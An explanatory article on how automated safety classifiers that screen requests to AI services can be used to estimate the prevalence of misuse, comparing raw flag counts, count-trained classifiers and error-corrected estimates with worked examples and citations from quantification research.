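# Training safety classifiers to count unsafe traffic: do they estimate misuse rates better than classifiers trained to flag?

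## What is the difference between flagging unsafe requests and counting them?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use automated monitors to check what people send to those systems. A monitor gives a score to each item, which can be a single request, a conversation, or everything one account has sent. A higher score means the item is more likely to break the company's rules, for instance by asking for working malware or help with a fraud. The company chooses a threshold, and items that score above it are flagged. A scorer and a threshold together make a classifier, which sorts every item as unsafe or safe.

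A flag is mainly a reason to act on one item. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists the company's possible responses to a flag: steering or stopping the model's reply, warning the user, or closing the account. The same document also describes monitoring beyond single prompts and accounts "to understand the prevalence of particular harms". For that purpose, the number of harmful requests matters much more than which requests they were.

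*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures concern distress, not misuse, but the measurement problem is the same. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in how they are measured can have a large effect on the reported number. For example, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 harmless messages would flag 0.05% of traffic even if there were no messages of the kind it was meant to detect.

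Prevalence is the true share of items that are unsafe under a stated policy. If a company widens its definition of fraud, the prevalence of fraud rises even if its users' behavior doesn't change. Nobody observes prevalence directly, but the company knows what share of items its classifier flagged. The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to report that share without adjusting it. Researchers call this method "classify and count", and the result is the raw count.

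### Errors that cancel

Once somebody has established which items really were unsafe, each item falls into one of four boxes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| **Safe** | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, FP / (FP + TN). When unsafe items are rare, there are far more safe items to flag by mistake, so a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% can be wrong in much more than 0.1% of its flags. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, testing 10,000 people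 will flag about ten who are healthy and, at best, the one who is ill.

Flagging individual items correctly means keeping the total number of errors small, which is the sum of false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Accuracy, the share of items classified correctly, falls by the same amount for every error. When the goal is to count unsafe items, the two kinds of error offset each other. The classifier flags TP + FP items, where TP is the number of true positives, but the number of unsafe items is TP + FN, so the count is off by FP − FN. It is exactly right when there are as many false positives as false negatives. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on estimating totals of this sort, starts from this difference between a good classifier, which has a small FP + FN, and a good counter, which has a small |FP − FN|.

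A count can therefore be exact even when the classifier makes many errors. *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy classifier applied to 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are positive, meaning they belong to the class being counted. The classifier misses 170 of the positives and wrongly flags 170 of the 500 negatives. These 340 errors reduce its accuracy to 77%, but they cancel out in the count, so it still flags exactly 1,000 items.

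A classifier can also make fewer errors but count less accurately. Esuli and colleagues compare a classifier that makes ten false positives and ten false negatives with one that makes eight false positives and ten false negatives. The second scores higher on F1, a common measure that penalises the sum of the errors, but its count is two short. The first classifier's count is exact because its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

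The errors cancel only in the total. If the company closes one account by mistake and misses an attacker on another, the number in its report is correct, but both errors still affect people. Whether this matters depends on how the company will use the results. Esuli and colleagues give the example of a telephone company that surveys its customers to find those who may leave for a competitor. It needs their names so that it can call them with a better offer. In another example, a fast-food company asks people what they think of onions in cheeseburgers and only needs to know how many like them. Misuse monitoring poses a problem because the company may want to use the same flags both to identify individual cases and to count them.

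### Three thresholds for one scorer

An invented example shows how the two aims differ. Suppose 1,000,000 requests arrive and 1,000 of them are unsafe, a prevalence of 0.1%. The same scorer rates every request, and the company is considering three thresholds. At lower thresholds, the monitor flags more of the unsafe requests but also more of the 999,000 safe ones. The counts below are rounded to whole requests.

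| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Errors | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.005% | 700 | 300 | 50 | 350 | 750 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.02% | 800 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wide | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 1,099 | 1,899 |

The strict threshold makes the fewest errors, but the company would report a rate of 0.075%, a quarter below the true rate of 0.1%. The middle threshold makes 50 more errors and gives exactly 0.1%. The wide threshold catches the most misuse, but the company would report 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

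The usual scores for classifiers show little of this. Accuracy is 99.965% at the strict threshold, 99.96% at the middle one and 99.89% at the wide one. A monitor that never flagged anything would make 1,000 errors, so its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than at the wide threshold, even though it would report a misuse rate of zero. F1 is 0.80 at both the strict and middle thresholds, although the middle threshold gives an exact count and the strict one gives a count that is 25% too low.

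The strict threshold makes the fewest errors but undercounts unsafe requests. Moving to the middle threshold adds 250 flags, of which 100 are right and 150 are wrong. That is a net increase of 50 errors, so anyone who wants to minimise errors will keep the strict threshold. But without those 250 flags, the total is too low. When unsafe requests are rare, most doubtful requests are safe, so the best guess is to let each one pass, and the unsafe ones among them are left out of the count.

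George Forman's *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005) points out that a learning algorithm built to maximise accuracy will be biased towards the negative class when positives are in the minority, and so will systematically underestimate how many positives there are. This bias can be strong. Esuli and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment on 5,148 test sets in which a standard classifier, a linear support vector machine, made an average of 0.109 false alarms for the rarer class for each member of that class it missed. An exact count requires a ratio of 1. The strict threshold, with 50 false alarms to 300 misses, is somewhat better balanced, with a ratio of about 0.17.

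The raw count can also be too high, because companies do not always want the fewest errors. If a flag automatically blocks a reply, a company may decide that 999 wrongly blocked requests are too many and prefer the strict threshold. If a flag only sends the request to a human reviewer, the company may accept 999 wrong flags in order to catch 200 more unsafe requests than the strict threshold does. The raw count will then be too high.

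A current monitor shows how far this can go. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a technique in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds, and attaches a priority score for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. As a way of finding misuse it has been useful: Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But put those two rates into the invented traffic. One per cent of 999,000 safe requests is 9,990 false alarms. Add 780 correct flags, and the raw count is almost eleven times the number of unsafe requests. (The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, and not with the truth, so this is an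 illustration and not an estimate of how the monitor would perform.)

Most of the error in that calculation comes from the false positive rate, because it applies to 999 times as many requests as recall does. In the invented traffic, raising the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points adds about 100 flags, as many as raising recall by 10 percentage points.

### Training for the total or correcting it

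Esuli and colleagues credit Forman with the name "quantification" for the task of estimating prevalence with a trained system. One of his examples was counting the news articles about terrorism each month. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, quotes the modern definition from Forman's 2008 paper, in which a quantifier takes in a whole batch of cases and returns its best estimate of the number in each class, whereas a traditional classifier takes in one case at a time. The definition does not assume that the labelled training data have the same mix of classes as the batch. Quantification is difficult because the mix can change. If a company's misuse rate never changed, it could keep reporting the share of misuse in its labelled data and would not need a monitor to estimate it.

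Forman also noted that accurate classification is enough for an accurate count but isn't necessary, because errors can cancel out. It might therefore be possible to count well with a mediocre classifier or less training data.

Epidemiologists had faced the same problem decades earlier, because a screening test is also a classifier. Keith and O'Connor (2018), in *Uncertainty-aware generative models for inferring document class prevalence*, trace the standard correction for a test's errors to Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of a disease's prevalence and set out how to adjust it.

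Correcting for a test's errors can more than halve the estimated rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, describes a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test gives a false positive for about 3% of uninfected people, which would account for roughly seven of the 12 positives. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but this estimate is very uncertain because the false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

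Amazon has run into the same problem in monitoring its product catalogue for wrong information, which normally requires people to audit samples of listings. Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues warn in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* that simply replacing the auditors' decisions with a classifier's generally leads to large biases in the reported rates.

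There is wide agreement that counting an ordinary classifier's flags is not enough, but disagreement about the remedy. Suppose a developer has some labelled requests and must report how many requests in a large unlabelled batch are unsafe. It could train a classifier with an objective that rewards a correct total, and report the raw count from this count-trained classifier. Or it could train a classifier in the ordinary way, for accuracy on each request, then measure its recall and false positive rate and use them to correct the count, which gives the adjusted count. Tasche traces the first approach, which makes no correction, to a 2010 suggestion by Esuli and others.

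In the invented example, correction seems like the better option. A developer who knows the two rates at the strict threshold can subtract the 50 expected false alarms from the 750 flags and divide the remaining 700 by the recall of 0.7, which gives 1,000. The same calculation gives 1,000 from the 1,899 flags at the wide threshold. The developer can therefore choose the threshold that is most useful for acting on requests and still report the right rate.

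But the example assumes that recall and the false positive rate are already known. At a false positive rate of 0.005%, a developer would have to label 100,000 safe requests to see about five false alarms, too few to support a precise correction. A classifier trained to count is appealing because it avoids this correction. However, its misses and false alarms may balance in the labelled data but not in the traffic, if only because the prevalence there is different. Correction carries a similar risk, since recall and the false positive rate may also change between the labelled data and the traffic. The choice between the two methods depends largely on which is more likely to hold in the traffic, the balance of errors or the measured rates.

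## How can a classifier be trained to count?

In 2010, Andrea Esuli and Fabrizio Sebastiani suggested training classifiers to count, but they didn't build one. By 2015, three papers had implemented versions of the idea, and they differed on whether the raw count still needed correction.

Esuli and Sebastiani (2015), in *Optimizing Text Quantifiers for Multivariate Loss Functions*, reported their classifier's raw count without tuning the threshold or adjusting the count afterward. They argued against adjustment because the rates it relies on, measured on held-out parts of the training data, didn't hold in later data. On a collection of news stories, an ordinary classifier's average recall was 44% on the held-out data but only 36% on the following year's stories. On medical abstracts, average recall rose from 20% to 31%.

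Barranquero, Díez and del Coz (2014), in *Quantification-oriented learning based on reliable classifiers*, also left their counts uncorrected, but mainly to see what the new training did by itself. They thought a correction might improve their classifiers further. Milli, Monreale and colleagues (2013), in *Quantification Trees*, did correct the counts of their specially trained classifiers, because correction made the estimates more precise. Only Esuli and Sebastiani argued outright that the right training makes correction unnecessary. They also reported smaller errors than ten alternatives, including the adjusted count, while Barranquero and colleagues found mostly insignificant differences.

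### Why one mistake has no fixed cost

Most learning algorithms use a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on one labelled item. They add up the losses over all items and adjust the classifier to reduce the sum. This works well when the goal is few errors, because each false alarm or miss adds one to FP + FN regardless of the results on other items.

Assigning a fixed loss to each error doesn't work for a total. At the strict threshold in the invented example, the monitor makes 50 false alarms and 300 misses, so its count is 250 too low. One more false alarm reduces the gap to 249. At the wide threshold, it makes 999 false alarms and 100 misses, so its count is 899 too high, and a false alarm on the same request increases the gap to 900. Whether wrongly flagging that request improves the count depends on the monitor's other errors, so its loss can't be set in advance.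 Kar, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Online Optimization Methods for the Quantification Problem* that this is true of every measure of counting error.

The learning algorithm therefore has to evaluate a whole batch of labels at once. Esuli and Sebastiani used SVMperf, which Thorsten Joachims published in 2005, as did Barranquero and colleagues. SVMperf is a support vector machine, a method that learns a weight for each feature of an item (for text, typically the words in it) and flags the item if the weighted sum is above zero. An ordinary support vector machine treats each labelled item as a separate training example, whereas SVMperf treats the entire labelled set as a single example whose correct answer is the complete list of labels.

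Suppose there are n labelled requests. Request i has a list of features xᵢ and a true label yᵢ, which is +1 if the request is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. Let x stand for all the requests together, y for the full list of true labels, and y′ for any other list of labels that a classifier might produce. The weights w give each list a score:

score(y′) = w · Ψ(x, y′), where Ψ(x, y′) = (1/n) Σ y′ᵢ xᵢ

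The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added, and Σ is a sum over all n requests. The list with the highest score is always the one that labels each request by the sign of w · xᵢ. The finished classifier can therefore flag requests one at a time, like any other linear classifier. Only the training is different. SVMperf looks for the weights that make

½ w · w + C ξ

as small as possible, provided that every wrong list y′ satisfies

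score(y) − score(y′) ≥ Δ(y, y′) − ξ

Here Δ(y, y′) is the loss for the whole batch if the classifier outputs y′ when the truth is y. The slack ξ, which can't be negative, lets the true labels fall short of the required margin, and the constant C sets how heavily training penalizes that shortfall. The true labels must outscore every wrong list, and by a larger margin the more that list would distort the total. If the errors in a wrong list cancel out, Δ is zero and the true labels need no margin over it.

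With n requests there are 2ⁿ − 1 wrong lists, too many to check. SVMperf instead builds a short working set. In each round it finds the list that violates the rule most, adds it to the set and solves the problem again. It can find that list because Δ depends only on the four boxes of the outcome table. If P requests are unsafe and N are safe, there are at most (P + 1)(N + 1) different tables, and the algorithm can find the highest-scoring list for each table by sorting the requests.

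This is practical for small data sets. With about 12,800 news stories, Esuli and Sebastiani needed an average of 4.7 seconds per classifier, against 2.1 seconds for an ordinary support vector machine. They considered this faster than using the ordinary classifier with a correction, because measuring the two rates for the correction in the way Forman recommended means training that classifier another 50 times. But a labelled set as large as the invented traffic would have about a billion possible tables. Partly for this reason, Kar and colleagues developed faster methods that update the classifier as data stream in, and others have since applied the idea to neural networks.

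SVMperf can use any loss that can be calculated from the table. *QuaPy* (2021), which describes a software library for quantification, lists five versions of SVMperf that differ only in Δ.

### How wrong is a wrong total?

Esuli and Sebastiani used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With two classes, it is

KLD(p, p̂) = p ln(p / p̂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p̂))

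where p is the true prevalence, p̂ is the estimate and ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the estimate is exact and has no upper limit. There are two simpler measures, the absolute error |p̂ − p| and the relative error |p̂ − p| / p.

The choice matters a great deal for rare classes. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2018) compares two estimates of the share of deaths a disease causes, both one percentage point too high.

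| True share | Estimate | Absolute error | Relative error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0096 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

Overestimating the rare disease by a factor of about a hundred could make it look like an epidemic, but the absolute error doesn't reflect this. The relative error is a thousand times larger for the rare disease than for the common one, and the divergence is about 18 times larger. Sebastiani doesn't conclude that relative error is always better. An airline that sells extra tickets to make up for no-shows loses the same number of seats whether it guesses 5% instead of 10% or 15% instead of 20%. Misuse rates seem more like disease rates, since a developer will care if misuse doubles, even from 0.1% to 0.2%.

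The divergence is infinite if a monitor flags nothing while some misuse exists, so researchers usually add half an item to each class before calculating it. It also treats overcounts and undercounts of the same size differently. If the true rate is 0.1%, an estimate of 0.05% has a divergence of 0.00019, about twice that of an estimate of 0.15%. Sebastiani warns that a system trained on a lopsided measure will drift toward the kind of error the measure penalizes less, which here would mean reporting too much misuse. Esuli and Sebastiani wrote that they would train on relative error instead if that were the right measure.

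Barranquero and colleagues wanted a score that ran from 0 to 1, and rejected the divergence because it has no upper bound. They defined the normalised absolute score, or NAS:

NAS = 1 − |FN − FP| / max(P, N)

P and N are again the numbers of unsafe and safe items, and max(P, N) is the larger of the two. An exact total scores 1 and the worst possible total scores 0. When unsafe items are rare, the denominator is far larger than P. In the invented traffic it is 999,000, so a monitor that never flags anything still has a NAS of 0.999, the same as its accuracy. Barranquero and colleagues note that NAS becomes almost the same as accuracy when positives are scarce, and in their experiments classifiers trained on NAS alone behaved much like ordinary ones.

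### Perfect totals from useless classifiers

The weakness of all these measures is that they give a perfect score whenever false alarms equal misses, no matter how many of each there are.

Suppose the company ignores what its users write and flags 1,000 of the million requests at random. On average, one flagged request will be unsafe. The 999 false alarms then cancel out the 999 unsafe requests the monitor misses, so the reported rate of 0.1% is correct. If misuse doubled the next month, the company would flag another 1,000 random requests and report 0.1% again. The middle threshold gives the same total in the first month, but if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, it would report about 0.18% in the second. That is below the true rate of 0.2%, but the company could still see that misuse had risen.

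A classifier can even count perfectly when every one of its flags is wrong. Barranquero and colleagues use a data set of 150 irises, with 50 flowers from each of three species, and ask for a count of the third species. One of their two example classifiers flags all 50 flowers of the first species and no others. Its count will therefore fall if the third species becomes more common at the expense of the first. On the original data set, a pure counting loss gives this classifier the same score as one that correctly identifies every flower of the third species.

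Kar and colleagues call it "fairly paradoxical" to make the counting error the only objective. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Barranquero and colleagues observe that SVMperf has some built-in protection, because it compares every wrong list with the true labels and so favours classifiers that get individual items right. Esuli and Sebastiani trained on the divergence alone and still got a respectable classifier, with an F1 of 0.755 on the news stories against 0.777 for the ordinary method. But Barranquero and colleagues found that training on NAS alone produced very poor classifiers in some cases.

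Their remedy was to reward recall as well. The Q-measure is a weighted harmonic mean of recall and NAS, built in the same way as the F-measures used to evaluate search engines:

Q = (1 + β²) × recall × NAS / (β² × recall + NAS)

The user chooses β. At β = 0 the Q-measure is recall, at β = 1 recall and NAS have equal weight, and as β grows the Q-measure approaches NAS. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a classifier with recall near zero scores low even if its total is exact. Barranquero and colleagues suggest β = 2, which puts more weight on the total than on recall.

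The measures rank the monitors in the invented example very differently. (The divergence for the monitor that never flags includes the extra half item.)

| Rule | Flags | Recall | Relative error | Divergence | NAS | Q-measure (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.0066 | 0.99900 | 0 |
| Flag at random | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Strict | 750 | 70% | 25% | 0.00004 | 0.99975 | 0.92 |
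| Middle | 1,000 | 80% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Wide | 1,899 | 90% | 90% | 0.00026 | 0.99910 | 0.98 |

Under the Q-measure, random flagging drops from a perfect score to 0.005. But the measure ranks the wide threshold first, even though the company would report nearly twice the true rate with it. NAS hardly varies between these monitors, so recall determines the ranking. The middle threshold would rank above the wide one only if β were above 12. Barranquero and colleagues chose β = 2 using data sets in which between 8% and 78% of the items were positive, where NAS has much more influence.

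### Trees and other mixtures

Milli and colleagues combined the two aims differently, using decision trees. A decision tree sorts items through a series of questions about their features and gives every item in a final group, or leaf, the same label. A learning algorithm builds the tree one question at a time. It normally chooses the question that best separates the classes, but in a quantification tree it chooses the one that most improves the balance of errors.

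For each class c, the algorithm calculates

E_c = |FP_c − FN_c|

where FP_c and FN_c are the numbers of items wrongly put into class c and wrongly left out of it. It squares these values, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives one error for the whole tree. The gain from a question is the tree's error before the split minus its error afterwards. The algorithm picks the question with the largest gain, and stops splitting a group when no question has a gain above zero.

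Milli and colleagues also tried a criterion that takes account of the number of errors:

E_c = |FP_c² − FN_c²| = |FP_c − FN_c| × (FP_c + FN_c)

For the unsafe class, this comes to 250 × 350 = 87,500 at the strict threshold and 899 × 1,099 = 988,001 at the wide one. But it doesn't solve the problem of random flagging, which still gets 0 × 1,998 = 0, the same as the middle threshold, because the number of errors has no effect when the total is right. The way a quantification tree labels its leaves probably protects it from absurd solutions. Each leaf takes the label of the majority of its training items, so a tree can't flag a group that consists mostly of safe requests.

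Their stronger version uses many trees, each built from a random selection of the records and features, as in Breiman's random forests. Instead of combining the trees' votes on each item, as a normal forest does, it averages the trees' corrected estimates of the prevalence.

Kar and colleagues added several more mixtures. The simplest is a weighted average,

C × BA − (1 − C) × KLD

in which C is now a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks, and BA, the balanced accuracy, is the average of recall and the share of safe items left unflagged. Random flagging has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and the middle threshold one of 0.90, so the mixture easily tells them apart. At low prevalence, though, it has the same trouble as the Q-measure. The wide threshold has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, and its divergence of 0.00026 is too small to outweigh that unless C is below about 0.005. A developer who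 wants to use one of these mixtures for rare misuse would have to set the weights for that prevalence, and can't safely take them from experiments on more common classes.

### Changing the loss, the settings or the threshold

A classifier trained to count still produces its estimate by labelling items and adding up the labels, so *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) treats classifiers trained on a counting loss as variants of classify and count. "Training to count" can also mean a much smaller change than a new loss, and it helps to distinguish three kinds of change when reading claims about it.

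Replacing the loss is the most thorough change because it alters the weights, and so can change how the classifier ranks requests. It requires a learning algorithm, such as SVMperf, that can handle a loss for a whole batch.

A developer can instead keep the ordinary loss and use the counting error to choose the learning algorithm's settings (hyperparameters). *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) does this for two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and SVMperf. Both have a setting that controls how closely the algorithm fits the training data, and the experimenters tried ten values of it, from 0.0001 to 100,000. For each value, they estimated the class shares in many samples of held-out labelled data, then kept the value with the lowest absolute or relative error. They needed many samples because each one gives only one estimate of the shares, which a bad setting can get right by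 luck. They consider a comparison of counting methods biased if it uses settings chosen by classification error. Esuli and Sebastiani, by contrast, changed the loss but left all settings at their defaults, because the best settings for the training data might not be the best for later data.

The smallest change is to the threshold. The developer trains a classifier in the usual way, then moves the threshold until the number of flags on labelled data equals the number of unsafe items. This is the count-matched threshold, the middle one in the invented example. The scores don't change, so the requests stay in the same order. Forman also moved thresholds, but to make the correction more stable. One of his rules sets the threshold where recall is 50%, and another sets it where recall exceeds the false positive rate by the widest margin. Neither rule produces a raw count that anyone could report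 directly.

Tasche observes that the three papers that implemented count-training all stress that the classifier should flag as many items in the training data as are really positive. Moving the threshold is enough to meet this condition, at least approximately, for any classifier with fine-grained scores. An exact total on the labelled data is therefore not evidence that the new loss was needed. To justify the extra work, the new loss would have to rank requests better for counting, or give totals that stay closer to the truth when the traffic changes.

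## When does the raw count equal the true rate?

A count-matched threshold gives the right total on the labelled data. Whether it still does next month depends on how the traffic has changed. Researchers have mostly studied prior probability shift, in which prevalence changes but safe and unsafe requests each look the same as before. For example, twice as many people might ask for malware, but with the same mix of wordings.

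González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, illustrate this with handwriting. A program trained to read the digits 0 to 9 then has to read binary numbers by the same writers. Eight of the ten digits no longer appear and the other two are much more common, but a 0 still looks like the 0s in the training data. Other papers call this kind of change "label shift" or "target shift".

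Under prior probability shift, the proportion of unsafe requests changes, but what unsafe and safe requests look like does not. The classifier applies the same rule to every request, so its recall and false positive rate stay fixed. Experimenters can produce this condition by randomly deleting positives or negatives from a labelled test set, as Forman did to get test sets with anywhere from 5% to 95% positives. Real traffic isn't guaranteed to meet the condition, and González and colleagues warn that it is difficult to meet or verify in practice. It is still a useful starting point because it isolates the effect of a change in prevalence.

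### Each classifier is right at one prevalence

Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Unsafe requests make up a share p of the traffic, and the classifier flags a share r of them. Safe requests make up the remaining 1 − p, and it flags a share f of those. The raw count, as a share of all traffic, is therefore

p̂ = p × r + (1 − p) × f = f + (r − f) × p

Subtracting the true prevalence gives the error:

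p̂ − p = f − (1 − r + f) × p

Since r and f are fixed, the error is a straight line in p. With no misuse at all, the error is f, because every flag is a false alarm. If every request were unsafe, the error would be −(1 − r), the miss rate with a minus sign. In between, the line crosses zero once, at

p* = f / (f + 1 − r)

The raw count is too high when prevalence is below p* and too low when it is above. Only a perfect classifier, with r = 1 and f = 0, gives the true rate at every prevalence. Forman expected simple counting to work where the two classes are as easy to tell apart as German and English news articles.

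Every other classifier, even a very bad one, is exactly right at one prevalence. Tasche compares this to a broken clock, which is also right at a certain time of day. He points out that the error can't exceed the larger of the false positive rate and the miss rate, but when misuse is rare, this limit can be far larger than the rate being measured. For the middle threshold in the invented example, the limit is 20 percentage points, and the rate the company wants to measure is 0.1%.

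The crossing point can be far from the prevalence being measured. In *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical classifier that detects solar panels in satellite pictures of roofs. It correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town where 100 of 1,000 houses have panels, it finds 98 of them and adds 27 false alarms, so its count of 125 is 25% too high. In a city of 10,000 houses with the same prevalence, it counts 1,250 instead of 1,000. More data doesn't help, because the false alarms grow in proportion. By the formula for p*, this classifier would count correctly only if 60% of the roofs had panels.

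Language models that grade other models' answers have the same problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. On average, the reported accuracy is too high if the model's true accuracy is below 75%, and too low if it is above 75%.

### What the company would report as misuse changes

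The middle threshold has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of about 0.02%, so its crossing point is 0.1%. The table shows how its count changes if the million requests contain more or less misuse and the two rates stay the same.

| True prevalence | Unsafe requests | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.020% | – |
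| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 200 | 0.028% | +180% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 400 | 200 | 0.060% | +20% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.100% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 200 | 0.180% | −10% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 198 | 0.820% | −18% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all of the traffic is safe in every row. Only the number of correct flags rises and falls with the amount of misuse. The false alarms therefore make up for the misses only when there are about 200 misses. These figures are averages, and an actual count would vary by chance, but the standard deviation in the 0.1% row is only about 19 flags, so chance can't explain errors as large as those in the other rows.

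Under prior probability shift, every change in misuse also looks smaller than it is, because the difference between two raw counts is the true difference multiplied by r − f. At the middle threshold this factor is just under 0.8, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points appears as a rise of 0.08. The percentage changes a company might report can shrink much more. If misuse doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%, the reported rate would go from 0.028% to 0.036%, an increase of 29%. A new safeguard that eliminated 90% of the misuse in the original traffic would appear to have eliminated 72% of it.

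Apart from chance variation, the raw count rises and falls with the true rate as long as recall is higher than the false positive rate and both stay the same. A company that only wants to know whether misuse went up or down could therefore use the raw count. But the comparison can be badly wrong if recall or the false positive rate differs between the things being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one language model to grade two others on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The factor r − f was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A second grader also got the order wrong. A developer comparing misuse between two products or two languages would run the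 same risk if its classifier worked better on one of them.

### The false positive floor

The first row of the table has no misuse, but the company would still report a rate of 0.02%. However much the company reduces misuse, the reported rate will on average stay at or above the false positive rate, f.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a test, the classifier wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore used 3.2% as a floor, treating any raw rate below it as a true rate of zero. That may be reasonable for review comments, but a misuse monitor with the same floor could not measure a prevalence of 0.1%. The floor is also uncertain because it is based on only three errors.

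### Why false positives matter most for rare classes

Dividing the error by the prevalence gives the relative error:

(p̂ − p) / p = f / p − (1 − r + f)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for content that breaks Pinterest's rules. Misses can reduce the count by at most 100%, which happens if the classifier finds nothing. The term f / p has no such limit and doubles each time the prevalence halves, while the rest of the formula stays the same.

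Dobi and colleagues give an example with the same prevalence, recall and false positive rate as the wide threshold in the invented traffic, so the estimate is again 90% too high. They therefore tune their labelling system mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping recall at or above a minimum.

Better recall can even make the raw count less accurate. Suppose misuse has fallen to 0.01% and the company improves the middle threshold's recall from 80% to 100% without adding any false alarms. The classifier now flags 300 requests instead of 280, although only 100 are unsafe, because the 20 misses had offset 20 of the false alarms. If the company instead halved the false positive rate and left recall at 80%, the classifier would flag about 180 requests, and the relative error would drop from 180% to 80%.

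Dobi and colleagues also treat unusual rises in their estimates as suspect until someone has checked them, because labelling errors push the estimate up when violations are rare. This only happens when the violation rate is below p*. A misuse rate of 0.2% is low, but the middle threshold already gives too low a count at that rate.

The same pattern appears in systems that don't count flags. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a database match a criterion by adding up each record's estimated probability of matching. When its developers applied one initial set of calibrated probabilities to their whole study, the estimates added up to 2.26 times the true total for criteria that matched under 1% of the records, and 0.90 times for criteria that matched over 20%. The developers describe a pull toward the average rate in the calibration data, though they add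 that prior probability shift, a change in the mix of classes, may not be the only cause. In 2005, Forman had rejected adding up probabilities because probabilities that are correct for one mix of classes become incorrect when the mix changes.

### What training can and cannot change

The relative error can also be written as

(p̂ − p) / p = (1 − r + f) × (p* / p − 1)

The first factor is the steepness of the error line, which is also the share of any change in misuse that the raw count leaves out. The second factor depends on how far the prevalence is from the crossing point. The next table compares the three thresholds with two other rules whose raw counts are exactly right at a prevalence of 0.1%. One rule flags 0.1% of requests at random. The other uses a hypothetical better scorer, which misses 50 of the 1,000 unsafe requests and makes 50 false alarms.

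| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Exactly right at | Share of a change lost | Reported at zero misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Strict | 70% | 0.005% | 0.017% | 30% | 0.005% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Wide | 90% | 0.1% | 0.99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Better scorer | 95% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |

Each of the three thresholds gives a raw count that equals the true rate at a different level of misuse. The strict threshold's count was a quarter too low at 0.1% misuse, but would be exact at one-sixth of that rate. The wide threshold's count would be exact at about 1%. The wide threshold's line is also flatter than the middle one's, but the company can't get both that flatness and an exact count at 0.1% by moving the threshold, because doing so also changes the rate at which the count is exact. To get both,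 it needs a scorer that separates unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately.

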